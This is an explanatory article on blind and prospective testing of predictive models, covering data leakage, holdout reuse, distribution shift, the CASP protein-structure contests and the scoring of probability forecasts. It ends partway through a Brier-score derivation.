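# Blind and prospective tests of AI predictions, and the track record that would justify relying on them

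## Why predictions are tested before the answer is known

A predictive model takes what people know about a case and predicts something they do not know yet, such as the shape of a protein, the path of a storm or the outcome of an election. Anyone who wants to use such a model has to judge how often it will be right. Researchers in several fields make models predict before anyone involved knows the answer and have outsiders score the results, because they have learned to distrust success rates measured on old cases.

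A recent study of cancer trials illustrates the trouble with testing on old cases. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four language models the designs of 675 late-stage trials that had already ended and asked how likely each was to be completed rather than stopped early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.844. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing at random gives 0.5. GPT-5.5's AUC fell to 0.647 on 136 other trials whose final status first appeared in the public registry after its training data ended on December 1, 2025.

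Memory probably accounts for some of the fall. When Fezzi showed GPT-5.5 only a trial's design, without its title or registry number, the model still produced the exact eight-digit number for 426 of the 675 old trials, which no one could guess from a design. But the later trials differ in kind from the earlier ones and may be harder. The AUC of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell almost as far, from 0.899 to 0.722, even though its training data ran to June 2026 and could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 later trials.

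Similar comparisons give mixed results. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a growing set of medical cases, found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases published after their training data ended, though the largest drop was only about 4%. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no significant change when language models ranked possible drug targets. A score on old cases may therefore be inflated a lot, a little or not at all, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

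### Backtests, blind predictions and prospective tests

A prediction can be scored only if it is definite, such as "a 70% chance that this trial finishes" rather than "this trial looks promising".

A backtest, or retrospective test, scores a model on cases whose outcomes are already on record. The term "backtest" comes from finance, where it means running a proposed trading strategy on historical market data (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014, *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*). In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the predictions before the outcomes exist, or at least before anyone involved knows them. By this standard, even Fezzi's second set of trials was a backtest, since the registry already held the outcomes when the models answered in October 2026.

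A blind prediction is made without access to the answer, even if someone else has it. A test can therefore be blind without being prospective. Since 1999 the CCDC, a crystallography data centre in Cambridge, has run contests in predicting how molecules pack into crystals. According to CCDC's *CSP Blind Tests*, the organisers choose molecules whose crystal structures someone has already worked out in the laboratory but not published. Participants receive a flat diagram of each molecule and a note on any solvent in the crystal, and they have a year to submit their predictions.

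A blind test, in which the organisers already know the answers but withhold them, is quick because nobody has to wait for the outcomes. It depends on the answers staying secret and on the organisers choosing the cases fairly. A prospective test requires less trust in the people running it, but it takes as long as the outcomes take to arrive.

A single blind or prospective test adds a few entries to a track record, which is the full set of a forecaster's scored predictions, including the failures.

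### Four ways a backtest flatters a model

The best-documented problem is leakage: information about the answers reaches the model through its training data, its tools or the design of the test. Fezzi found a neat instance in the trial registry itself. The registry's enrolment field looks like part of a trial's design, but for a finished trial it holds the number of patients who actually enrolled, and a trial that stops early enrols fewer. The median was 296 patients in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. Dividing actual by planned enrolment, with no model at all, sorts the trials at an AUC of 0.755. Planned enrolment, the only figure available when a trial begins, carries no signal. (Fezzi withheld the field to get the 0.844 for GPT-5.5.)

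Leakage has been found in many scientific fields. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's machine-learning work. All 22 reviews found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 papers.

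Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types in three groups. Sometimes researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, for instance by leaving duplicates of the same record in both. Sometimes they give the model an input it could not legitimately have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took blood-pressure drugs. And sometimes the test cases do not come from the population the claim is about, as when researchers claim to predict gene mutations in new patients but test on more images of the patients in the training data.

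Kapoor and Narayanan also reexamined research on predicting civil wars in detail. In four papers in leading journals, political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using training and test data together. In another, some inputs were proxies for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

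This evidence does not show what share of machine-learning papers have leakage, because the reviews are not a random sample of science and some reviewers set out to find problems. Kapoor and Narayanan present their count as a lower bound, which seems right because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

Tuning a model on its test set can inflate its measured accuracy even when no data has leaked. Researchers normally check a finished model on data they have set aside, called the holdout. If they repeatedly check the model against the holdout and adjust it, the model gradually comes to fit chance patterns in the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned each point one of two labels with equal probability,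 so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. Their imaginary analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and the holdout, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on that same holdout. The result was over 63%. Finance has the same problem on a larger scale, because a computer can try millions of variants of a trading strategy and keep the best. According to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), analysts rarely report how many variants they tried, so investors cannot tell how far to discount the best result.

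A researcher who chooses the metric after seeing the results can report the same forecasts as a success or a failure. In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an AUC of 0.767 with the full registry record, which sounds respectable, but AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks cases. The model answered 0% or 100% for most trials, and when Fezzi scored the probabilities, it did worse than a forecast that gave every trial the same historical completion rate.

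Statistical evidence suggests that researchers use this kind of freedom. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts. Too many were just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the customary cut-offs for calling a model "good" or "excellent", and too few were just below. This pattern doesn't show that any particular paper is at fault, but honest measurement alone is unlikely to produce it. Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined 76 articles that claimed to beat standard numerical methods for solving the equations of fluid flow. Sixty of them used a weak baseline.

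Publishing only successes makes whole fields, as well as single models, look better than they are. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* found that more than 80% of the completed studies in its sample had disclosed no findings after three years, so readers cannot know what those studies found.

Fresh questions do not protect against this last problem. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers, so no votes exist in advance for a model to memorise. Yet Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tried 27 before it released Llama 4. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though they support the charge with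 data and simulations.)

A prospective test closes two of the four routes, because nobody can leak an outcome that does not exist yet or tune a model to it. To close the other two, somebody has to commit publicly to the model, the metric and publishing the result. *External validation of machine learning models* proposes that researchers publicly deposit the finished model, with all its parameters, before they test it on outside data. But *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that registration of such studies is still voluntary.

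### When the new cases differ from the old ones

A model can pass a fair test and still fail in use because the later cases differ from those in the test. Statisticians call this distribution shift. It is any difference between the joint distribution p(x, y) of the test cases and that of the cases in use, where x is what the model receives about a case and y is the outcome. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out the usual classification, which has three kinds of shift.

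Suppose a café owner predicts from the day's temperature whether the café will run out of ice cream. Then a heatwave brings days hotter than any the owner learned from. This changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, but customers still buy what they always would have at a given temperature, so p(y|x), the chance of the outcome given the input, stays the same. This kind of change is called covariate shift. It would not hurt a forecaster who had learned the correct relationship at every temperature, but most have learned it only over the range they have seen.

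Flu season changes how common flu is, p(y), but not the symptoms it causes, p(x|y). This is called prior probability shift, or label shift. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough, as do 20% of people without it. If 5% of the population has flu, a person with a cough has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. If 30% has flu, the same calculation gives 63%. A doctor who still uses the 5% rate in flu season will underestimate the chance that a patient with a cough has flu, but one who knows the new rate can correct the forecast by redoing the calculation.

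Suppose a rival café now opens across the street. The weather hasn't changed, but hot days no longer end in a sell-out. This is concept shift, in which the relation p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example: certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that pointed to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards point to COVID-19. The new relation can't be worked out from the old data, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

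A study in psychiatry shows how much accuracy prediction models can lose when the setting changes. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used data on 1,513 patients from five trials of schizophrenia drugs to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the models' success rates for patients who reached remission and for patients who did not. Chance is 0.5. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build them and 0.60 on patients held back from the same trial, so a good part of the original figure came from fitting noise. On the other trials they averaged 0.54, and only three of the 20 pairings of training trial and test trial beat chance.

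Remission rates ran from 24% to 47% across the five trials, but a change in that rate alone cannot explain the last drop, because balanced accuracy scores patients who remitted separately from those who did not. Either the patients differed in some other way, or the relation between their characteristics and their recovery must have changed. Chekroud and colleagues consider both explanations but cannot tell which is right. The result is troubling because the trials shared the same diagnosis, symptom scale and four-week mark, and ordinary clinics vary far more. A prospective test would not have removed the difficulty, since it measures performance only under the conditions that hold while it runs.

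### Accuracy, trust and reliance

Accuracy is how closely past predictions matched outcomes. Trust is a belief about the next prediction. People rely on a forecast when they act on it in a way that will harm them or others if it is wrong. Any of these three can easily be present without the others. A doctor may trust a model's warning and still order a blood test before operating, while a caseworker who doubts a risk score may follow it anyway because there are forty files on the desk.

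A credible test can also be a reason to rely on a model less. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to use thousands of facts about each family to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households, including school grades and eviction. The organisers withheld half of the outcomes, so the predictions were blind. Among 160 teams, the best predictions had about 20% less squared error than guessing the average for grades and material hardship, and about 5% less for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables did nearly as well. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers in criminal justice and child protection to ask whether the accuracy they can achieve suits the intended use.

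The track record needed to justify relying on AI predictions depends on what an error would do. A use is high-stakes when a wrong prediction can cause someone serious harm. A decision is irreversible when nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable expense or harm once they appear. Either can occur without the other. A central bank that misjudges inflation may hurt millions of people, but it can change its interest rate at the next meeting. A homeowner who fells an old oak because of a mistaken forecast of storm damage does little harm but can't undo it. Reversible decisions also let a track record improve, because people can see errors and adjust. When a decision is irreversible, the first error may do lasting damage before anyone can adjust.

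A record of accurate predictions is a reason to trust the next one only to the extent that the new case resembles the earlier ones. Even then, that trust is a reason to rely on the prediction only to the extent that someone could bear the consequences if it were wrong. What actions, then, does a good record justify, and can any record justify one that can't be undone?

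## Blind community assessment in protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists have therefore long tried to calculate the shape from the sequence.

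Researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods since 1994 in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. Participants predict structures that experimenters have not yet made public, and independent scientists score the predictions. Over three decades, the methods have gone from barely useful to about as accurate as experiments for many proteins. CASP is probably a large part of why other biologists believed that the methods had become this accurate.

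### A round of CASP, step by step

CASP17, the 2026 round, began by asking experimenters for structures they had solved, or were about to solve, but had not released. Experimenters could offer a structure through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when they deposited it in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. In its call for targets, CASP (2026) asked for structures that would become public before September. Models cannot have learned structures that are still unpublished, which prevents the most direct kind of leakage. Some predictions are prospective because the deadline passes before the experiment has produced a structure, while the rest are only blind and rely on the experimenter to keep the structure confidential.

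From late April to the end of July, the organisers released sequences on working days. Automatic servers usually had 72 hours to return a prediction, and teams of human experts had two weeks. The windows for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, were often shorter because laboratories can solve some RNA structures very quickly. CASP (2026) lists one RNA of 97 building blocks whose window opened on May 4 and closed on May 6.

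Participants get no scores until the season is over, so they can't tune a method to the answers the way Dwork and colleagues' imaginary analyst did. They may submit up to five models of each target, and they mark one as their first choice. Scoring the best of the five overstates how well a method would work in practice, since someone using it on a new protein would not know which of the five to pick. Scoring the first choice avoids this.

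The assessors decide how to measure success. They may not compete in the parts they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly. This prevents competitors from choosing metrics that favour their own predictions. Assessors start from the criteria of earlier rounds but may add new ones after the predictions are in, though they have no entry of their own to favour. CASP also arranges a second assessment for some categories. In 2022 the organisers of RNA-Puzzles, an older series of blind tests, scored the RNA predictions separately from CASP's own team and with different metrics. Das and Kretsch (2023) report that both teams ranked the same groups first, second and third.

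CASP posts all the predictions and their numerical scores on its website, including the failures. Groups that don't describe their methods get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. A group can still enter several methods and advertise the one that did best, but everyone can see how the others did. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, companies could keep their weaker versions private.

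The assessors also compare entrants with standard tools. In 2024, entrants working on drug-like molecules had to beat controls they had not picked, including AutoDock Vina, a popular traditional program, and AlphaFold 3, then the newest version of Google DeepMind's structure predictor (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

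### How CASP measures accuracy

The main score for a single protein chain is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and counts the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström of its true position. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring amino acids in a chain sit about 3.8 Å apart.) It repeats the count for distances of 2, 4 and 8 Å, looking for the most favourable overlay each time, and averages the four percentages:

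GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and the model places 40 of them within 1 Å, 65 within 2 Å, 85 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å. The score is (40 + 65 + 85 + 98) / 4 = 72 out of 100.

An average of squared errors would let one bad stretch dominate. If a model puts 90 amino acids in exactly the right place but a loose tail of ten ends up 30 Å away, its GDT_TS is 90, while its root-mean-square error with the 90 lined up is about 9.5 Å, which would normally mean the whole model is worthless. But GDT_TS measures only the backbone, so a model can score above 90 and still misplace the side chains in the pocket where a drug would bind.

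Many proteins work as complexes, in which several chains bind together. CASP's interface contact score (ICS) measures how correctly a model joins the chains. It combines precision (P), the share of predicted contacts between chains that are real, with recall (R), the share of real contacts that the model predicted, using the formula ICS = 2PR / (P + R). If the real interface has 50 contacts and a model predicts 40, of which 36 are right, then P is 0.9, R is 0.72 and the score is 0.8.

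### How the results changed opinion

Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, recall that assessors in the early rounds mostly asked whether the methods were of any use at all. The organisers now see the question as how close the field is to not needing experiments.

Most of the improvement came in the 2018 and 2020 rounds. For about a decade before that, the best group in each round had a median GDT_TS of around 40 or less on the hardest targets, which are proteins with no known relative whose structure could serve as a guide. In 2018, DeepMind's original AlphaFold, which used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, came first with just under 60. According to DeepMind, AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on the hardest targets in 2020 and 92.4 across all targets. CASP's organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results, and they concluded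 that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem for single chains.

DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, the metric or the judges, and CASP had reported for 26 years that no one could do this. The result won acceptance quickly. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold AI's biggest breakthrough in science so far, and later that year two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

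Predictions of protein complexes also improved in 2022, when other groups adapted AlphaFold 2 to model how chains bind. According to CASP's summary of that round, accuracy as measured by the interface contact score had almost doubled since 2020.

### The 2024 round in detail

CASP16 drew 110 research groups, which entered 200 methods and submitted over 128,000 predictions. Laboratories in 15 countries supplied the 101 targets.

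Scores for single proteins at CASP16 barely changed from 2022, although AlphaFold 3 had come out in the meantime. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions are now as close to the experimental structure as the experiment's own error allows. The assessors split some large proteins into parts, which gave them 54 units to score. For 33 of them, the best model scored at least 90. Of the other 21, 18 came from proteins of 500 amino acids or more. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one prediction for every unit had the correct overall fold. It also lists difficulties with truncated sequences, irregular stretches and chains that change shape when they bind to another chain.

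These figures use the best model that anyone submitted for each target. No user could obtain that accuracy, because nobody knows beforehand whose model will be closest. In 2024, the best single entrant, an automatic server called Yang-Server, scored only slightly below the combined best, and AlphaFold 3 scored slightly below Yang-Server. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 had the same median, but AlphaFold 2 failed more often, scoring more than ten points lower than AlphaFold 3 on seven targets. Users may well benefit more from fewer bad failures than from another point on the median.

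When predictions score this high, errors in the experimental structures also limit what the assessment can measure. For three targets, the assessor who checked the predictions against the raw electron microscopy data could suggest corrections to the experimental structures. A score of 93 rather than 95 may therefore reflect an error in the experimental structure, not in the prediction.

For complexes, the median interface contact score over 40 targets was about 0.8, again counting only the best model of each target. That was somewhat higher than in 2022, though the assessors suspected the targets were a little easier. But the assessors rated more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

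Many of the hard targets paired an antibody with the molecule it binds. One team, kozakovvajda, did much better than the rest on these targets by combining a physics-based program with very large numbers of AlphaFold runs, but it still scored poorly on three of eight.

CASP16 also initially withheld the stoichiometry, the number of copies of each chain in the complex. Participants in earlier rounds had always received it, although working biologists often don't have it. Many groups worked it out for about 70% of targets, usually from related complexes. The earlier scores had therefore overstated how well the methods would do in ordinary use.

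Predictors did badly on the 42 RNA targets. When no related structure existed to serve as a template, almost every submission was poor, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. The models usually got the double-helix sections right but rarely the unusual pairings that hold the rest of the molecule in shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a lack of training data, since the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. In *RNA Puzzles*, Miao (2026) lists similar faults in more recent programs, including physically impossible knots and clashes, and judges AlphaFold 3 "not much better" than the alternatives.

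RNA is also the area where blind testing has most tempered enthusiasm. CASP cites its 2024 round and a later Kaggle contest as evidence against some researchers' claims that deep learning had solved RNA and DNA structure prediction.

The drug companies Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia gave CASP unpublished structures of 228 small, drug-like molecules bound to proteins. Deep learning clearly beat traditional methods at predicting how each molecule sits in its protein, but often fell short of experimental accuracy. All 228 molecules bind to one of four proteins, 189 of them to the same one, and the Protein Data Bank already held structures of these proteins with other molecules attached. CASP's organisers call the set relatively easy, and the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a drug target that no one has studied before.

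### Proteins without known relatives

AlphaFold and its successors rely heavily on evolutionary information. They align the sequences of related proteins from many species and detect positions that change together, since two amino acids that touch often have to change as a pair. They can also use the solved structure of a related protein as a template. They have less information to use when a protein has few known relatives, and this is the main form of distribution shift in structure prediction.

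Antibodies are an extreme case because an animal's immune system makes a new one within weeks of an infection. The antibody and its target therefore have no long shared evolutionary history from which a model could infer where they touch.

In the terms of the previous section, this is covariate shift. New proteins may look unlike the old ones, but the physics that turns a sequence into a shape stays the same. Forecasters of elections or epidemics can't assume that the processes they predict will stay the same. The stability of physics is one reason AlphaFold 2's record from 2020 is still useful to biologists, and why it would be a mistake to expect records in other fields to stay useful for as long.

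CASP deliberately seeks out difficult tests. For 2026 the organisers asked laboratories for viral proteins, very large proteins, proteins with few relatives, and antibody complexes unlike one another. They also favoured prediction categories in which deep learning has yet to succeed. They stopped asking outside groups to judge the accuracy of single-protein models, a task that has become too easy to be informative.

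The search can also correct guesses about where models will fail. Over the last three rounds, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that membrane proteins, an obvious worry, had scores indistinguishable from those of other proteins, though on only 15 units. Having few relatives seemed to matter only slightly for single proteins, but CASP16 had hardly any such targets, so the result may not hold and there is good reason to ask for more of them.

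Changing the targets makes it harder to compare rounds, because lower scores may reflect either worse methods or harder targets. One remedy is to run the same program, unchanged, on each new set. If AlphaFold 2's score rises from one round to the next, for example, the targets have become easier.

The change of emphasis may already have drawn people to the neglected problems. In 2024, 66 groups submitted RNA predictions to CASP. By early June 2026, partway through the season, 103 groups had done so, and CASP had released more RNA targets than protein targets (CASP, 2026).

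### CASP17: the first results

Researchers discussed the CASP17 results in Rome around the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, describe a strong showing by a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin:

- **Single proteins:** first on the combined score and on the accuracy of the overall structure.
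- **Stoichiometry:** first in predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains.
- **Protein complexes:** first for immune complexes and for complexes overall, both in the first stage, before CASP revealed the stoichiometry, and in the ranking that combined the first stage with the second.
- **Complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA:** first among automatic servers.
- **Accuracy estimation:** first on all three sets of models, for protein complexes and single nucleic acids.

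The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side, estimates the quality of each candidate structure and keeps the best.

The announcement comes from the winning Tianjin team's own supercomputing centre and gives ranks without scores. A biologist can't decide from a rank alone whether to use a method. In 2024, Vfold came first for RNA even though almost all predictions made without a template in that field were poor. The Tianjin team's first place on immune complexes could mean that it can now predict most of them, or only that it failed less often than the other teams. The announcement also has no results for drug-like molecules or for proteins that switch between several shapes.

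### Knowing which predictions to trust

A biologist with a new protein has a predicted structure and nothing to check it against. The biologist can learn from CASP's averages how often the method succeeds in general, but needs to know whether this particular prediction is right, and which parts of it are, to decide what to do next.

Modern methods estimate their own accuracy, and CASP considers a structure without such estimates to be "of very limited value". AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it will match experiment. DeepMind advises users not to interpret regions that score below 50. A biologist might design an experiment around a pocket that scores 95 and ignore a loop that scores 40.

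CASP tests these accuracy estimates in the same way as the structures. Participants submit an estimate for each amino acid along with the model, and assessors compare estimated with actual accuracy once the experimental structure is available. For proteins, CASP has found the estimates consistently reliable. Reliable estimates are arguably as important to users as accurate structures, because a method that fails on one protein in ten does much less harm if it flags the failures.

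A separate category tests programs that judge other people's models. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes the 2024 tasks: rating a complex as a whole, rating its parts, and picking the best five models from thousands. A group called MassiveFold generated those thousands of models by running AlphaFold about 8,000 times for many of the targets. The best programs were largely able to pick out models with accurate interfaces. But when CASP gave the same models to the structure predictors, only some of the weaker groups improved, and the best predictions generally got no better.

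An interface that AlphaFold scores at 0.7 does not necessarily have a 70% chance of being right, because the raw scores are not probabilities. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) convert these scores to probabilities with a standard method, isotonic regression. This uses models of known quality to estimate how often those with a given raw score pass a quality threshold, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. If 55% of past models with scores near 0.7 passed, a new model with that score gets a probability of 55%. Elofsson and colleagues obtain well-calibrated probabilities this way, but the conversion holds only for complexes that resemble those used to fit it.

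An AI system may predict good structures without being able to tell which of its predictions are good. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI agents that write and run their own code could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

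The good record of self-estimates is also limited to proteins. CASP first asked for self-estimates for RNA, DNA and drug-like molecules in 2026. Predicted structures are least reliable for these molecules, so users most need to be warned of errors in them, but they also have the least evidence that self-estimates will provide that warning.

### Weak points of the design

CASP has few targets, especially where the results are most interesting. If kozakovvajda succeeded on five of eight antibody targets, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. CAMEO, a sister project run from Basel, collects more targets by testing automatic servers every week. The Protein Data Bank publishes the sequences of new structures a few days before the structures themselves, and CAMEO sends the sequences to the servers before the structures appear. But it takes whatever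 the archive is about to release, much of it easy, and it has no human assessors to look into odd results. CAPRI (Critical Assessment of PRedicted Interactions) tests predictions of how proteins bind to each other and runs a round whenever a suitable target becomes available. It now assesses complexes jointly with CASP, and *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (2025) describes how the two merged their systems.

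The targets are also limited to structures that experimenters have solved. In 2024, 97 of the 101 structures came from X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy, which work best on molecules that form crystals or keep a stable shape. Only two targets were collections of shapes rather than one fixed structure, although many proteins move a lot or have no fixed shape at all. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, call the prediction of single proteins "largely solved", and the evidence supports them for the kinds of proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. CASP provides little evidence about other proteins, because nobody has an experimental answer to compare the predictions with.

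The many entrants are far from independent of one another. Most methods in 2024, especially the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold, and the best groups in most categories were only slightly more accurate than AlphaFold alone. Even if a hundred groups agree on a structure, they may all be repeating the same AlphaFold error. It is probably no coincidence that the most notable advances on antibodies and RNA that year came from teams that combined AlphaFold or other deep learning with older physics-based methods.

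A round of CASP also can't be reused, because later models may train on its structures once the Protein Data Bank publishes them. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang discusses a recent benchmark in which general-purpose language models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds on the same task, and attributes their success to memory. Tu (2026) complicates this explanation in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, which reports that the latest Claude models could predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins. These included 56 proteins that had no close earlier relative and first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models seem to have learned something general about protein sequences, though predicting a sequence is a different task from predicting a shape. Only new targets can settle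 such arguments, so CASP has to keep running and needs funding to do so.

CASP's funding has been uncertain. CASP (2024) told participants that it did not expect to award its usual travel fellowships because of an "extremely tight funding situation". In July 2025, boboviz (2025), a user of a protein-research forum, relayed a report by the news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about 12 months. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. None of this shows that the results favour DeepMind, and anyone can recalculate the scores from the public predictions. The choice of categories and targets is harder for outsiders to check, and a sponsor that also competes could influence that choice without changing any scores.

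## Scoring probabilities: calibration, informativeness and baselines

CASP's assessors can lay a predicted structure over the real one and measure the distance between them. Forecasts of events are harder to score. Rain either falls or doesn't, so one day's weather cannot show whether a 30% chance of rain was the right forecast. Meteorologists developed much of the theory for scoring such forecasts, starting with an argument about tornado forecasts.

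### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began predicting twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results for the first three months:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
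| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which over the whole table is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could say "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, and be right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

Finley did know something about tornadoes, though. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen later found that a tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts but only 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts. Finley also predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while Gilbert's forecaster, who always said "no tornado", would have predicted none. The percentage correct hides this because most of it comes from the 2,680 easy cases in which no tornado was forecast and none occurred.

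Gilbert tried to remove the credit due to luck. If Finley's 100 tornado forecasts had nothing to do with the weather, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of them would have come true by chance. Subtracting these from both the 28 correct tornado forecasts and the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast, observed or both gives (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or about 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random guesser the rest. The infallible forecaster's share is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. The same table therefore yields 0.97, 0.22 or 0.52, depending on the scoring method. Köppen doubted that any single number could adequately describe a set of forecasts.

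Much of Finley's difficulty came from having to answer yes or no. A 28% chance of a tornado is a serious warning, even though "tornado" will be wrong most of the time. As Murphy recounts, a writer named Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary rain forecast might well justify a tornado warning, because so much more is at stake. A forecaster who states the probability lets the people affected weigh the stakes for themselves. (The Signal Service went the other way. According to NOAA, the US weather agency, it banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts, partly for fear of mass panic.)

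### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster uses, the event happens on a fraction p of the occasions when the forecast is p. In symbols, with Y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if not,

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 days, of which 6 are rainy, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

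The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, picks up the difference. A's error is 0.7 on the 30 rainy days and 0.3 on the 70 dry ones:

A: (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21

B: (6 × 0.9² + 54 × 0.1² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.15

B is more informative because B's forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when it is not. Confidence alone doesn't achieve this. Suppose forecaster C recognises the same two kinds of day as B but says 0% on the 60 drier days and 100% on the 40 wetter ones. C is wrong by the full amount on 22 days, the 6 drier days when it rains and the 16 wetter days when it doesn't, and scores 0.22. That is worse than A's score, although A can't tell one day from another. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore advise forecasters to make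 their forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as they can while staying calibrated.

A little algebra separates C's two qualities. Take all the days on which a forecaster gives the same probability P, and let f be the fraction of them on which it rains. The average squared error on those days is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = (P − f)² + f(1 − f).

The piece (P − f)² is the penalty for miscalibration. The piece f(1 − f) is what would remain if the forecaster had said f. Now average over all the groups of days, giving each group k a weight w equal to its share of the days, and write r for the overall rate of rain. The average of f(1 − f) equals r(1 − r) minus the average of (f − r)², because the total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. So

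Brier score = Σ w(P − f)² − Σ w(f − r)² + r(1 − r).

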